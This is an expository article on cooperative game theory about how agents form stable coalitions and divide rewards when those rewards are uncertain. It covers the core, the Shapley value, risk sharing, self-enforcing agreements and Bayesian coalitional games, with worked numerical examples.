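# Coalition formation when agents are uncertain about the reward

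## Coalitions, stable agreements and what agents may not know

In coalition formation, agents decide whom to work with and how to divide what they earn together. The agents may be people, companies or computer programs. The subject belongs to cooperative game theory, but by the early 1990s it had also been taken up by researchers in multi-agent systems, who study programs that bargain and cooperate. In practice, agents often have to commit before they know what each possible group would earn, though much of the theory assumes that everyone knows this in advance.

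In *Forming Coalitions in the Face of Uncertain Rewards*, Ketchpel (1994) gives the example of people who want to start a technology company. A scientist has an idea for a product but does not want to commit until the company has start-up money. The financial backers first want a thorough evaluation of the product, and they prefer a president with standing in the industry. The president has reservations about some of the people already involved. So each waits for the others. Even once they agree to work together, they may argue about whose contribution matters most, because the profit they are dividing does not exist yet.

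We first consider the problem without uncertainty. We call the agents the scientist, the backer and the president. A *coalition* is a group of agents who agree to act together and divide what they earn, and the *grand coalition* contains every agent. The *value* of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total reward that S earns and can divide among its members. Describing a coalition by this single number requires two assumptions. The first is *transferable utility*, which Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games*: players can transfer payoff to each other one to one through something like money, so the total is all that matters about what a coalition can achieve. The second is that outsiders' actions cannot change the total.

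An agent's *outside option* is what it can get without joining the coalition under discussion. A coalition *blocks* an agreement if its members could all do better by breaking away together. The *core* is the set of agreements that no coalition blocks. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. The core is a demanding standard because any possible coalition can rule out an agreement, even a coalition that would soon break up itself.

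### When a stable agreement exists

Suppose each of the three agents earns 20 alone, any two of them earn 50 together, and all three earn 90 together. They consider an equal split, (30, 30, 30). No agent wants to leave alone, because it would earn 20 instead of 30. No pair wants to leave either, because the two would earn 50 together instead of 60. The equal split is therefore in the core.

A pair stays as long as its members together receive at least 50 of the 90, which means the third agent can receive at most 40. The core therefore consists of every division that gives each agent between 20 and 40, including uneven ones such as (40, 30, 20). If the scientist insists on 45, with 25 for the backer and 20 for the president, those two will leave because they receive 45 together and can earn 50 without the scientist.

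Now let the pair values vary. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three payoffs. Stability requires

x₁ + x₂ ≥ v(12), x₁ + x₃ ≥ v(13), x₂ + x₃ ≥ v(23).

Adding the three lines puts each payoff on the left twice. The payoffs sum to 90, so the left side is 180 however the agents divide the money. A stable agreement can therefore exist only if the three pair values sum to at most 180. In the example they sum to 150. If every pair could earn 65, the pair values would sum to 195 and no division would be stable. Starting from the equal split, the scientist and the backer would leave and take 32.5 each. The president, now alone with 20, could offer the backer 36 to change partners and still keep 29. The scientist would then have 20 and good reason to make the next offer. If the pair values are 70, 60 and 50, they sum to exactly 180 and the only stable agreement is (40, 30, 20).

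The sum over pairs is not quite the whole test. The agents must also be unable to earn more than 90 by splitting into separate groups, whether as three individuals (60 in the example) or as a pair and a loner (70). Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found the condition that covers all such cases for any number of agents. Take a collection of coalitions and give each coalition S in it a positive weight λ(S), chosen so that the weights of the coalitions containing any given agent add up to 1. Such a collection is *balanced*. The core contains at least one agreement if and only if, for every balanced collection,

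Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where the sum runs over the coalitions in the collection and N is the grand coalition. Serrano reads the weights as shares of time. Each agent divides one unit of working time among the coalitions it belongs to, all members of a coalition give it the same fraction, and the condition requires that no such timetable out-earn the grand coalition. With three agents, each pair can run half the time. That timetable earns ½ × 150 = 75 in the example, which is below 90, and multiplying both sides by two gives back the test with 180.

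For larger groups the timetables become less obvious. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, give a case with four agents in which agent 1 spends a third of its time with each of the others, and the other three spend two thirds of their time together. Their programs generate all the collections that matter for up to seven agents. Those collections depend only on the number of agents, not on what the coalitions earn, so one list works for every game of that size. This is convenient when the values are uncertain, since an analyst can run the same tests on each set of values that might be true.

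### Two other ways to divide the reward

The core may contain many agreements or none, but designers of negotiation protocols usually want a rule that always produces an answer. Two such rules recur in research on uncertain rewards.

The *Shapley value* gives each agent the average amount it adds to the coalition's value, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the example, an agent adds 20 if it joins first, 30 if second and 40 if last, so every agent's Shapley value is 30.

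Davis and Maschler (1965) introduced the *kernel* in *The kernel of a cooperative game*. It is the set of divisions at which any two agents can threaten each other equally. The scientist's threat against the backer is the largest gain, possibly negative, over present payoffs that any coalition with the scientist but without the backer could make. At (30, 30, 30), the scientist would lose 10 by leaving alone, and the scientist and the president would together lose 10 by leaving as a pair, so the threat is −10. All the other threats are also −10.

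The two rules agree here only because the agents are interchangeable. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) works through a game in which agents earn nothing alone, the three pairs earn 4, 3 and 2, and all three agents together earn 6. The kernel is (3, 2, 1), while the Shapley value is (2.5, 2, 1.5), which gives the weakest agent more. Both rules also give an answer when the core is empty. Serrano's example is a parliament of 100 seats with one party of 35 and five parties of 13, in which any majority captures the whole prize. Every division of the prize leaves some majority able to do better, yet the Shapley value still assigns a third to the large party and two fifteenths to each small one. These shares assess each party's bargaining power but do not prevent any party from leaving.

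### Three kinds of uncertainty

So far, we have assumed that all three agents know the numbers 20, 50 and 90. Ieong and Shoham (2008), in *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, point out that this assumes both that each coalition's reward is a fixed amount and that the amount is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Either assumption can be false.

Now suppose the company's earnings depend on whether its product sells. A *state* is one possible way the world may be, and it determines the value of every coalition. The three agents together earn 120 if the product sells and 60 if it flops. Smaller groups would stick to safer work, so a pair earns 50 and a single agent 20 in both states. The agents now need a *contract*, an agreement that sets what each member receives in each state, rather than just three numbers. In each state, the payments can't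 add up to more than the coalition earns. The three can agree to equal shares, which give each agent 40 if the product sells and 20 if it flops, but they can't promise 30 each in both states because a flop would leave them 30 short.

In the mildest case, the agents do not know the state but all assign the same probabilities to the possible states. For example, they may have read the same market survey and accept that the odds are even. They then agree on how large the risk is, though they may differ in how much they mind it. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, trace models of this sort to Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot in the 1970s, who replaced each v(S) with a random amount whose distribution everybody knows.

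Private information is harder to handle. Ieong and Shoham give the example of a carpenter, a painter and a stone mason who are considering building houses together. Each knows his own skill but not the others', and the revenue depends on all three skills. Economists call an agent's private characteristics, such as its ability or its cost, its *type*. To keep such models manageable, researchers usually assume a *common prior*, which means that all the agents start from the same probabilities before anyone learns anything. Any later disagreement comes from seeing different evidence and would disappear if the agents pooled that evidence honestly, but they may have no reason to be honest.

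Agents may also start from different probabilities. The scientist thinks the product has an 80 per cent chance of selling, the backer 50 per cent and the president 20 per cent, and none of them is hiding a market report. Pooling their evidence would not change these estimates, because none of them has evidence the others lack. Ketchpel's model already gave each agent its own estimate of a coalition's value, and Grabisch and Lorenzini also drop the common prior from theirs. It is hard for an outsider to tell how often real disagreements come from different priors, since an agent with an unusual prior and an agent with private information may make exactly the same offers.

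### Before, between and after

Whether a contract is stable also depends on when the agents evaluate it. *Ex ante* means before anyone learns anything, *interim* means after each agent has its private information, and *ex post* means after everyone knows the state. Suppose the agents have the contract for equal thirds, with even odds that everyone accepts, and are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the expected payoff.

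Ex ante, each agent expects ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30. A pair expects 60 under the contract and could earn 50 by leaving. This is the same situation as in the original example, so nobody blocks.

Ex post, stability depends on the state. If the product sells, each agent has 40 and every pair has 80, so they stay. If it flops, each has 20, while any two could earn 50 without the third. No other division would have kept the company together, because the pair values still sum to 150 and twice the total is only 120. Everyone can therefore be right to sign a contract that somebody later wants to break, and the contract then lasts only if it is binding. Ieong and Shoham count a contract as blocked ex post if a coalition would block it in at least one possible state, so equal thirds fails. But Grabisch and Lorenzini find that definition "not very natural". They argue that one state has actually occurred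 by the ex post stage, so the ex post core should be the ordinary core of the game in that state. By their definition, equal thirds is stable if the product has sold.

The interim stage is the most delicate. Suppose the scientist has run a test and knows that the product will flop, while the other two know only that the test took place. The scientist now expects 20 from the contract and proposes leaving with the backer, who would receive 28 while the scientist received 22. A backer who still believed in even odds would value the existing contract at 30 and refuse. But a scientist who had seen a good result would expect 40 from the existing contract and would never offer to leave for 22. The backer should therefore infer that the result was bad and the existing contract is worth only 20, and accept the offer. Ieong and Shoham include this reasoning in their definition of interim blocking.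 An agent considering a new contract first rules out the states in which some other member, given what that member knows, would have rejected it.

### Why the classical test breaks down

To check whether a coalition blocks an agreement, we compare what its members receive now with what they could earn by leaving. When everyone knows every value, any agent can make this comparison for any other and get the same result. The president can work out that the scientist and the backer have no reason to leave, and can sign with some confidence.

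When agents have private information, even the amount that a coalition could earn by leaving becomes unclear. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, explain that v(S) has no single counterpart in general at the interim stage, because it would depend on how much the members tell one another. They may share all, some or none of what they know, and each possibility gives the coalition a different set of payoffs to choose from. For example, the contracts that the scientist and the backer would both accept depend on whether the backer has learned the test result, and the backer may learn it from the negotiation itself.

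Different priors also cause this problem for the grand coalition. At the probabilities given above, the scientist expects the company to earn 108, the backer 90 and the president 72. All three agree that the pair values sum to 150. Twice the scientist's estimate is 216, which is above 150, so the scientist concludes that there are many stable agreements. The president concludes that there are none, because twice the president's estimate is only 144. Both calculations are correct, and the classical definition has no rule for choosing which estimate to use as v(N).

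The test still does not work if each agent values its own payoff using its own probabilities. The argument about pairs relied on the three payoffs adding up to a fixed total, but the total of the agents' valuations depends on the contract they write. Under equal thirds, the scientist values the contract at 36, the backer at 30 and the president at 24, which makes 90. Suppose instead that the scientist takes all 120 if the product sells and the president takes all 60 if it flops. The scientist then values the contract at 96, the president at 48 and the backer at 0. These valuations sum to 144, which is more than even the scientist expects the company to earn.

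## Sharing an uncertain reward when everyone holds the same beliefs

The calculations are easier if the scientist, the backer and the president accept the same odds and none has private information. Nobody then has to work out what a partner's offer reveals. They still have to decide who absorbs the loss if the product fails, and whether they can trust each other to honour that decision.

### Promising first and adjusting later

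In papers published between 1973 and 1977, Charnes and Granot proposed sharing the reward in two steps. The grand coalition promises each member a payoff before the reward is known, then adjusts the promises to match what it earned once the reward is known.

As Grabisch and Lorenzini explain, the total promise is a quantile of the coalition's random value. The agents choose a number α between 0 and 1 and promise

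x(N) = min { t : F(t) ≥ α },

where F(t) is the probability that the grand coalition earns t or less. Suppose the company is equally likely to earn any amount between 60 and 120. With α = ½, the agents promise the median, 90, and fall short half the time. With α = ¼, they promise only 75 and can keep their word in three cases out of four.

To divide the promise, Charnes and Granot considered how likely each coalition is to earn more on its own than its members are promised. Suppose each pair is equally likely to earn any amount between 30 and 70. If the promises are (30, 30, 30), each pair is promised 60 in total and would earn more on its own with probability ¼. If they are (40, 30, 20), the backer and the president are promised only 50 in total, and would earn more with probability ½. Charnes and Granot's solution, the *prior nucleolus*, makes the largest of these probabilities as small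 as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It therefore ranks the equal promises above the uneven ones.

For the second step, Granot suggested dividing the actual reward in proportion to the promises. If the agents were promised 40, 30 and 20 and the company earns 60, they receive about 26.7, 20 and 13.3.

This method needs only a separate distribution for each coalition's value. Habis and Herings (2011), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, object that this omits how the values move together. A pair that prospers exactly when the company fails is a greater threat than a pair that fails along with it, even if the two pairs' values have the same distribution. The method also ignores how much each agent minds risk. Under Granot's rule, the agent promised the most absorbs the largest shortfall, even if it tolerates losses poorly. Gutjahr, Kovacevic and Wozabal (2020), in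 *Risk-Averse Bargaining in a Stochastic Optimization Context*, say that almost all papers on cooperative games with random rewards assume risk-neutral agents.

### Dividing the average and the risk separately

Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, gave each agent its own preferences over random payoffs. Let X be the coalition's random reward and E[X] its average. Under their contracts, member i receives

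d_i + r_i (X − E[X]).

Member i receives d_i on average, plus a fraction r_i of any surplus or shortfall of the reward X relative to its expected value E[X]. The amounts d_i add up to E[X], and the fractions r_i are nonnegative and add up to 1. In one example, an agent whose bonds pay 5 with certainty forms a coalition with an agent whose asset pays 4 on average. The contract d = (5, 4), r = (0, 1) gives both agents what they had before. If they raise the first fraction above zero, the bondholder takes on some of the asset's risk. Suijs and colleagues chose this form instead of allowing any division of X into random payoffs because the general form is hard to compute with.

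To find out whether a coalition is worth joining, we need to put a price on the risk. An agent's *certainty equivalent* for a random payoff is the sure amount that it considers exactly as good. Suijs and Borm (1996), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, study agents for whom an extra sure dollar always raises the certainty equivalent by one dollar. For such agents, the amounts d_i only move money around within the coalition, so its total certainty equivalent depends on the fractions r_i alone. Write m_i for agent i's certainty equivalent. The most that coalition S can achieve is

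v*(S) = max over r of { E[X] + Σ m_i( r_i (X − E[X]) ) }.

The game v* assigns each coalition an ordinary number, so the tests for ordinary games apply to it. Suijs and Borm proved that the game with random rewards has a stable contract exactly when v* has a nonempty core.

Suppose the scientist and the backer consider a project without the president. Its earnings are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. Each could earn a guaranteed 20 alone, so the project has to be worth more than 40 to them together. Both have exponential utility, u(t) = −e^(−at), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. With normally distributed earnings, bearing a fraction r of the risk lowers an agent's certainty equivalent by ½ × a × r² × 20². If a is 0.2 for the scientist and 0.05 for the backer, the reduction is 40r² for the scientist and 10r² for the backer.

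| Scientist's share of the risk | Backer's share | Cost to scientist | Cost to backer | Value of the project to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If the two share the risk equally, they should stay apart, and no choice of d_i can help because the total is below 40. If the backer takes four fifths of the risk, the pair gains 2 by working together. They can set d_i at 22.6 for the scientist and 27.4 for the backer, which each considers as good as a certain 21. If the project then earns only 30, the scientist receives 18.6 and the backer 11.4. If the backer takes all the risk, the pair is no better off than apart.

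The shares 1/5 and 4/5 are the best possible because a little more risk would make either agent worse off by the same amount. If it hurt one of them less, the pair could gain by moving some risk to that agent. Suijs, De Waegenaere and Borm (1996), in *Stochastic Cooperative Games in Insurance and Reinsurance*, found that agents with exponential utility should take shares proportional to 1/a. Here 1/a is 5 for the scientist and 20 for the backer, which again gives shares of 1/5 and 4/5.

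Suijs and colleagues give an example of three car insurers with values of a equal to 1/3, 1/10 and 1/4. The insurers expect to pay out 380, 230 and 240 thousand dollars, or 850 in total. Separately, they consider their portfolios as bad as sure losses totalling about 954. If they pool the portfolios and divide the risk in the proportions 3, 10 and 4, this total falls to about 870. The cost of risk beyond the expected claims therefore drops from about 104 to 20, partly because the portfolios are mixed and partly because the least cautious insurer carries the most risk. Suijs and colleagues also proved that insurance games of this kind always have a stable contract. One such contract pays each insurer just enough to compensate it for the risk it accepts. An insurer then gains only by passing on its own risk, so it has little reason to seek new customers.

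The calculation works only if agents can put a finite price on every risk. Suijs and Borm give an example in which an agent has exponential utility and very large losses are probable enough that no finite, certain loss would be equally bad.

It also requires agents to rank any two random payoffs. Suijs and colleagues tried a weaker assumption, under which an agent prefers one random payoff to another only if it offers at least as good a chance of exceeding every possible amount, and a better chance for some amounts. In their example, two agents own the same technology, a third owns the raw material, and the finished good sells for a price anywhere between 0 and 6. One stable contract guarantees the owner of the material almost 6 and leaves the first producer with the price minus almost 6. The producer loses about 3 on average and gains a tiny amount at best. Because a gain is still possible,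 the weaker assumption does not rank zero above the contract, so the producer does not leave. *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players* (2024) uses *second-order stochastic dominance*, which ranks one payoff above another when every risk-averse agent would agree. The producer then leaves, because every risk-averse agent would rather have zero for certain than lose about 3 on average.

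### When nobody minds risk

A risk-neutral agent values its contract at d_i, whatever its r_i. If all the agents are risk-neutral, we can replace each coalition's random value by its expected value,

V(S) = Σ π(ω) · v_ω(S),

where π(ω) is the agreed probability of state ω and v_ω(S) is what S earns in that state. A binding contract is stable ex ante exactly when the expected payoffs of the members of every coalition S add up to at least V(S). A stable contract therefore exists exactly when the game V has a core. Ieong and Shoham proved the condition for contracts, and Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, used it to describe the whole set of stable contracts.

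If the members of S expect less than V(S) in total, they can leave, divide what they earn in each state, and use fixed side payments to spread the gain so that each expects more. If they already expect V(S) or more in total, no contract among themselves can raise every member's expected payoff.

The company earns 120 if its product sells and 60 if it flops. If the two outcomes are equally likely, V is the original game of 20, 50 and 90. That game has a core even though the flop state alone has none, so uncertainty makes agreement possible here by averaging a bad state with a good one. When every state has a stable division, uncertainty cannot prevent risk-neutral agents from reaching an agreement, because averaging those divisions gives a stable division of V.

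The condition also leaves the agents a lot of freedom. Grabisch and Lorenzini show that with n agents and k states, the agents can still choose (n − 1)(k − 1) numbers freely after fixing their expected payoffs. For the company, that leaves two numbers. Equal thirds give each agent an expected payoff of 30, but so does a contract that pays the scientist 60 if the product sells and nothing if it flops, and pays the other two 30 each either way. Risk-neutral agents are indifferent between the two contracts, but the backer and the president will prefer the second if they are even slightly risk-averse.

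### When the lucky agent can leave

So far, all the contracts have been binding. Habis and Herings show what can happen when they aren't, using an example with two risk-averse agents and two equally likely states. Together the agents earn 1 in either state. Alone, the first earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and the second earns the reverse. They would like to insure each other by taking ½ each in both states. If each has utility √x, for example, its gamble alone is worth as much to it as a certain ¼, half of what it gets with the insurance.

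But once the state is known, one agent can earn 1 alone and has no reason to accept ½. Both agents can foresee this before they know who will be lucky, and would agree to rule it out. They can't do so without a court or some other means of enforcement, so the only agreement that holds gives the lucky agent everything.

Partial insurance is still possible if the lucky agent has less to gain by leaving. Suppose it could earn only 0.7 alone. The agents can then agree that the lucky one takes 0.7 and the other 0.3, and neither will want to break this agreement later. With utility √x, each considers the agreement as good as a certain 0.48, nearly as good as full insurance. If the lucky agent could earn 0.5 or less alone, full insurance would need no enforcement.

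Habis and Herings studied this kind of stability through the *weak sequential core*. They assume that agents can discuss an agreement before the state is known but can make it binding only afterwards. A coalition's plan to leave counts against an agreement only if it is credible, meaning that no smaller group inside the coalition would later have a credible plan to break away. They define credibility first for single agents, whose plans are always credible, and then for successively larger coalitions.

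They proved that an agreement belongs to the weak sequential core exactly when it meets two conditions. First, in every state, the payoffs must lie in the ordinary core of that state's game. Second, no coalition can give all its members higher expected utility by choosing, for each state, a division from the core of its own smaller game. The first condition rules out any agreement for the three company founders, because the flop state has no core.

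The weak sequential core can be empty even when every state has a stable division. Habis and Herings give this example, with two equally likely states and agents who are all risk-averse:

| Coalition | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 140 | 140 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 20 | 140 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 140 | 20 |
| All three | 150 | 150 |

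The core contains only (10, 130, 10) in state 1 and only (130, 10, 10) in state 2, so agents 1 and 2 each face a gamble between 10 and 130. They could instead leave together before the state is known and take 70 each in both states. Neither would break that agreement later by going alone, since even the one favored by the state would earn only 50. The pair therefore has a credible plan to leave, and no agreement among all three holds.

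However, the pair's own agreement is less safe than this suggests. In state 1, agent 2 could abandon agent 1 and earn 140 with agent 3, who would otherwise have only 10. The definition of credibility doesn't cover this possibility because it includes only breakaway groups inside the pair. An agent deciding whether to trust such a plan would have good reason to consider outsiders as well.

A self-enforcing agreement always exists if the game is *convex* in every state, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. Habis and Herings construct such an agreement by putting the agents in a fixed order and paying each what it adds to those before it. In any group that might leave, the agent who comes last in the order can't get more than it adds to that group, and convexity means that it already receives at least that much, so it refuses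 to go. This argument works however the agents feel about risk. Németh and Pintér (2017), in *The non-emptiness of the weak sequential core of a transferable utility game*, later found a necessary and sufficient condition for a self-enforcing agreement to exist.

Whether an agreement lasts can also depend on the division rule. *Stochastic bankruptcy games* (2013) examines creditors who must divide an estate when both the estate and their claims are uncertain. Of the well-known rules it tests, only *constrained equal awards* gives a division in the weak sequential core. This rule pays every creditor the same amount, up to the amount each claimed. With an estate of 100 and claims of 30, 60 and 90, the creditors receive 30, 35 and 35.

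### Learning before signing

Early information can prevent insurance just as weak enforcement can. If the two agents who wanted to insure each other learn the state before they sign, even a perfectly enforceable contract won't help them, because the lucky agent will not agree to give up half of what it already knows it can earn. A free and accurate forecast would therefore leave both agents worse off, judged by their expected utility before it arrives.

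The same question of timing arises with environmental treaties, since governments may negotiate before or after they learn which countries pollution will hurt most. Suppose three countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 40. Two of them are vulnerable to pollution. Each cut is worth 25 to each vulnerable country and nothing to the third, no matter which country makes it. At first, nobody knows which country is not vulnerable.

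If they negotiate at this stage, each country has a two-thirds chance of being vulnerable. If all three cut, each expects a benefit of ⅔ × 75 = 50, which leaves 10 after its own cost of 40. If one stayed out, the other two would expect a benefit of only 33 each, less than the cost, so they would not cut either. Each country therefore has a reason to sign, and all three do. If they negotiate after learning who is vulnerable, the country that is not vulnerable refuses to sign. The other two still gain 10 each by cutting together, so they sign a smaller treaty, and the total gain falls from 30 to 20.

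This loss depends on the countries being unable to pay each other. The third country's cut would cost it 40 but bring the other two 50 in total, so they could pay it 45 to join and all three would do better than under the smaller treaty. Side payments can't restore lost insurance, though, because once the state is known, the lucky agent gains nothing by paying.

Information can also raise the total reward if it helps agents choose what to do. If the product flops, the company founders earn 60 together, but a pair and a single agent would earn 50 + 20 = 70. If they learned whether the product would sell before founding the company, they could all work together if it would sell and split up if it would flop. Their expected total would then be ½ × 120 + ½ × 70 = 95 instead of 90. But they would have to agree who works alone if the product flops, and no such agreement would be stable, because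 the agent left with 20 could always offer one of the other two a better deal.

### Values without probabilities

Agents who can't agree on probabilities because they have no basis for any may still be able to say that a coalition will earn between 60 and 120. *Advances in cooperative game theory under uncertainty* (Özcan and Weber, 2026) surveys models in which v(S) is such an interval, or a *fuzzy number*, which also grades how plausible each amount is on a scale from 0 to 1. One interval counts as at least as good as another only if both its ends are at least as high. Suppose each company founder receives the interval from 20 to 40. A pair then has the interval from 40 to 80, which doesn't count as at least as good as the certain 50 it could earn alone, because 40 is below 50. Risk-neutral agents with even odds would have accepted the same division. Subtracting intervals can also give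 invalid results. If three agents earn between 80 and 100 and two of them earn between 30 and 70, subtracting end from end would give the third a contribution "between 50 and 30". This makes it harder to extend rules such as the Shapley value, which depend on what each agent adds. Intervals spare the agents from inventing odds, but they leave out how likely a bad outcome is, which the agents need to know to price insurance. They also leave out whether a pair would do well in the same states as the company, so the agents can't tell when a partner will be tempted to leave.

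## Agreements among agents with different private information

An agent with private information about the reward will sign only contracts that look good to it given what it knows. Its willingness to sign is therefore evidence about the reward, which its partners should weigh before they sign. This is why the backer could treat the scientist's offer to leave the company as a sign that the product would flop.

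A theory of stable agreements has to decide how much the members of a breakaway group can learn from each other in this way.

### Common knowledge or pooled information

Wilson (1978), in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, defined two versions of the core for an economy whose agents hold different information. They differ in the *event*, or set of states, on which a coalition may act. In the *coarse core*, a coalition may act only on an event that is common knowledge among its members, and each member must expect to gain whatever private information it has within that event. In the *fine core*, members may pool their information, and each needs to gain only in the event that the pooled information identifies.

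The two answers differ for the founders if only the scientist knows whether the product will sell and the other two think the odds are even. Any two founders can earn 50 together in either state. Equal thirds pays each founder 40 if the product sells and 20 if it flops, so the scientist and the backer would get 40 between them from a flop. If they pool their information, the backer learns that the product will flop and the two leave, so equal thirds is not in the fine core.

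The equal split is in the coarse core, though. The scientist and the backer have no common knowledge beyond the fact that the product will either sell or flop, so a new contract between them must give the scientist more than 40 if it sells and more than 20 if it flops. That leaves the backer less than 10 if it sells and less than 30 if it flops, an average below 20, compared with 30 under the equal split. The backer and the president won't leave either, because they expect 60 together under the equal split and could earn only 50 on their own.

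Some contracts do pass the fine test. One pays everybody 40 if the product sells, and pays the scientist 40 and the others 10 each if it flops. After a flop, the scientist and either partner get 50 together, the most such a pair could earn. The backer and the president get only 20 together and would leave if they knew about the flop, but they can't know without the scientist. Under the contract, they expect a combined 50 on average, which is what they could earn as a pair.

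Under this contract, and every other contract that passes the fine test, the scientist bears none of the loss from a flop. The company must pay the scientist at least 40 after a flop to stop it leaving with either partner. To keep the backer and the president, the company must leave them together an average of at least 50 out of 90, so the scientist can average at most 40. The scientist therefore never receives less after a flop than after a success. Wilson made the general point that restricting communication preserves opportunities for insurance. Here, a split into equal thirds makes the scientist share the loss, but only as long as the scientist can't use its knowledge to recruit a partner.

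The fine core can also be empty. If each pair could earn 58, the scientist would need at least 56 after a flop but could average at most 32. That would leave the scientist at most 8 after a success, less than the 20 available from working alone. An equal three-way split would still be in the coarse core. According to Forges and Serrano, Wilson proved that the coarse core is never empty in his setting and gave examples in which the fine core is empty.

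Askoura (2019), in *An interim core for normal form games and exchange economies*, repeats a common criticism of that proof. Wilson let the grand coalition use all its members' information in writing a contract, while smaller coalitions could use only what was common knowledge among their members, which biases the comparison in favor of staying together. Askoura instead lets every coalition write contracts based on whatever its members will know when payments are due, even if they don't know it while they negotiate. The founders' example already treats pairs this way, since a pair may promise different payments for a success and a flop.

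### Ieong and Shoham's model

In Ieong and Shoham's model, agents draw inferences from the proposal itself. Their *Bayesian coalitional game* has a set of states, each with its own value v_ω(S) for every coalition S, and a common prior over the states. Each agent also has an *information partition*, which groups the states that the agent can't tell apart into information sets. When state ω occurs, agent j learns only which of its information sets contains ω. All the agents know each other's partitions, but not which information set another agent has observed.

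Their example has two agents and five states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Agent 1 alone | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 alone | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both together | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Contract: agent 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Contract: agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alternative: agent 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
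| Alternative: agent 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3 |

Agent 1 can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. Agent 2 can't tell state 2 from state 3. Both recognize state 5. Agent 1 is risk-neutral, while agent 2 values a random payoff at its average minus 0.2 times its variance.

The contract is stable ex ante. Agent 1 expects 4 from it and 3.1 from working alone. Agent 2 would also average 3.1 alone, but because that payoff is risky, it values working alone at only 2.6 and prefers the contract's certain 3. The two can't improve the contract together either, because it pays out everything they earn and agent 2 already bears no risk.

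Next, each agent observes its information set. If agent 1 learns that the state is 1 or 2, it expects 7 from the contract and 5 from working alone. If it learns that the state is 3 or 4, it expects 2.2 from the contract and 2 alone. In state 5, it receives 4 from the contract and could earn 3 alone. Agent 2 receives 3 from the contract whatever it learns. It values working alone at 2 in state 1, at about 2.3 when it can't tell state 2 from state 3, and at 3 in states 4 and 5. So neither agent wants to leave the contract to work alone.

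### How an attractive offer unravels

Now suppose that the state is 4 and someone suggests the alternative contract in the last two rows. Agent 2 knows the state and would receive 3.2 instead of 3. Agent 1 knows only that the state is 3 or 4, and would receive about 2.3 on average instead of 2.2. Both expect to gain, but both contracts divide the same total in each state, so agent 1 would lose in state 4. Its expected gain comes entirely from state 3, so it needs to ask whether agent 2 would agree to the alternative there.

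The reasoning starts in state 1:

1. In state 1, agent 2 would receive nothing instead of 3. It recognizes this state and would refuse, so both agents can rule out an agreement there.
2. When agent 1 learns that the state is 1 or 2, it therefore needs to consider only state 2, where it would receive 7.5 instead of 9. It would refuse. Before ruling out state 1, it expected 7 from either contract.
3. When agent 2 learns that the state is 2 or 3, it at first values the alternative at 3.3, more than the contract's 3. But agent 1 would refuse in state 2. In state 3 alone, agent 2 would receive 2.5, so it would refuse too.
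4. When agent 1 learns that the state is 3 or 4, only state 4 remains. It would receive 2.8 instead of 3, and it refuses.

Only state 5 is left, and both contracts give the same payoffs there, so the alternative doesn't block the original contract. No other alternative does either, because the original contract removes all of agent 2's risk within each of its information sets.

Ieong and Shoham call the general procedure *iterated elimination*. It starts with all the states and removes any information set in which its holder would not gain from the new contract, however the other members responded. It then repeats the test on the remaining states, because removing one state can make the contract unattractive in another. The procedure also tests groups of members, using events that are common knowledge within each group. The order of removal doesn't affect which states survive. A coalition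 blocks the old contract at the interim stage only if, in some surviving state, every member strictly prefers the new contract given its own information and the surviving states.

This definition assumes that agents reason carefully. In state 4, agent 1 knows that states 1 and 2 haven't occurred, but it still has to work out what would happen in them. It also has to know which states agent 2 can tell apart. If it stops reasoning after a step or two, it accepts the alternative and loses 0.2 to agent 2. A contract that is stable among careful reasoners may therefore not be stable among less careful ones. Grabisch and Lorenzini call this version of the core "quite complex" and leave information partitions out of their own model.

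Ex post, the original contract is no longer stable. In state 1, agent 1 gets 3 but could earn 5 alone. In state 2, agent 2 gets 3 but could earn 6. In state 3, agent 1 gets 1 but could earn 2. Ieong and Shoham require a contract to be stable in every state, which no contract can be here, because in state 1 the agents earn 7 apart and only 6 together. Under the definition that Grabisch and Lorenzini prefer, the contract is stable if state 4 or 5 has occurred. Under both definitions, the same agents would leave in the same states. The probability of a departure is one half, which matters to an agent deciding whether to rely on a contract that no court will enforce.

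### Three tests for risk-neutral agents

If all the agents are risk-neutral, nobody has to run the elimination. The ex ante test is the same comparison of expected values as for agents without private information, and Ieong and Shoham proved that similar tests work at the other two stages. A contract c is stable at each stage exactly when it satisfies these linear inequalities for every coalition S:

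- Ex ante: E[v(S)] ≤ Σ E[c_j].
- Interim: E[v(S) | I] ≤ Σ E[c_j | I], for every event I that the members of S could identify by pooling their information.
- Ex post: v_ω(S) ≤ Σ c_j(ω), for every state ω.

The sums run over the members of S.

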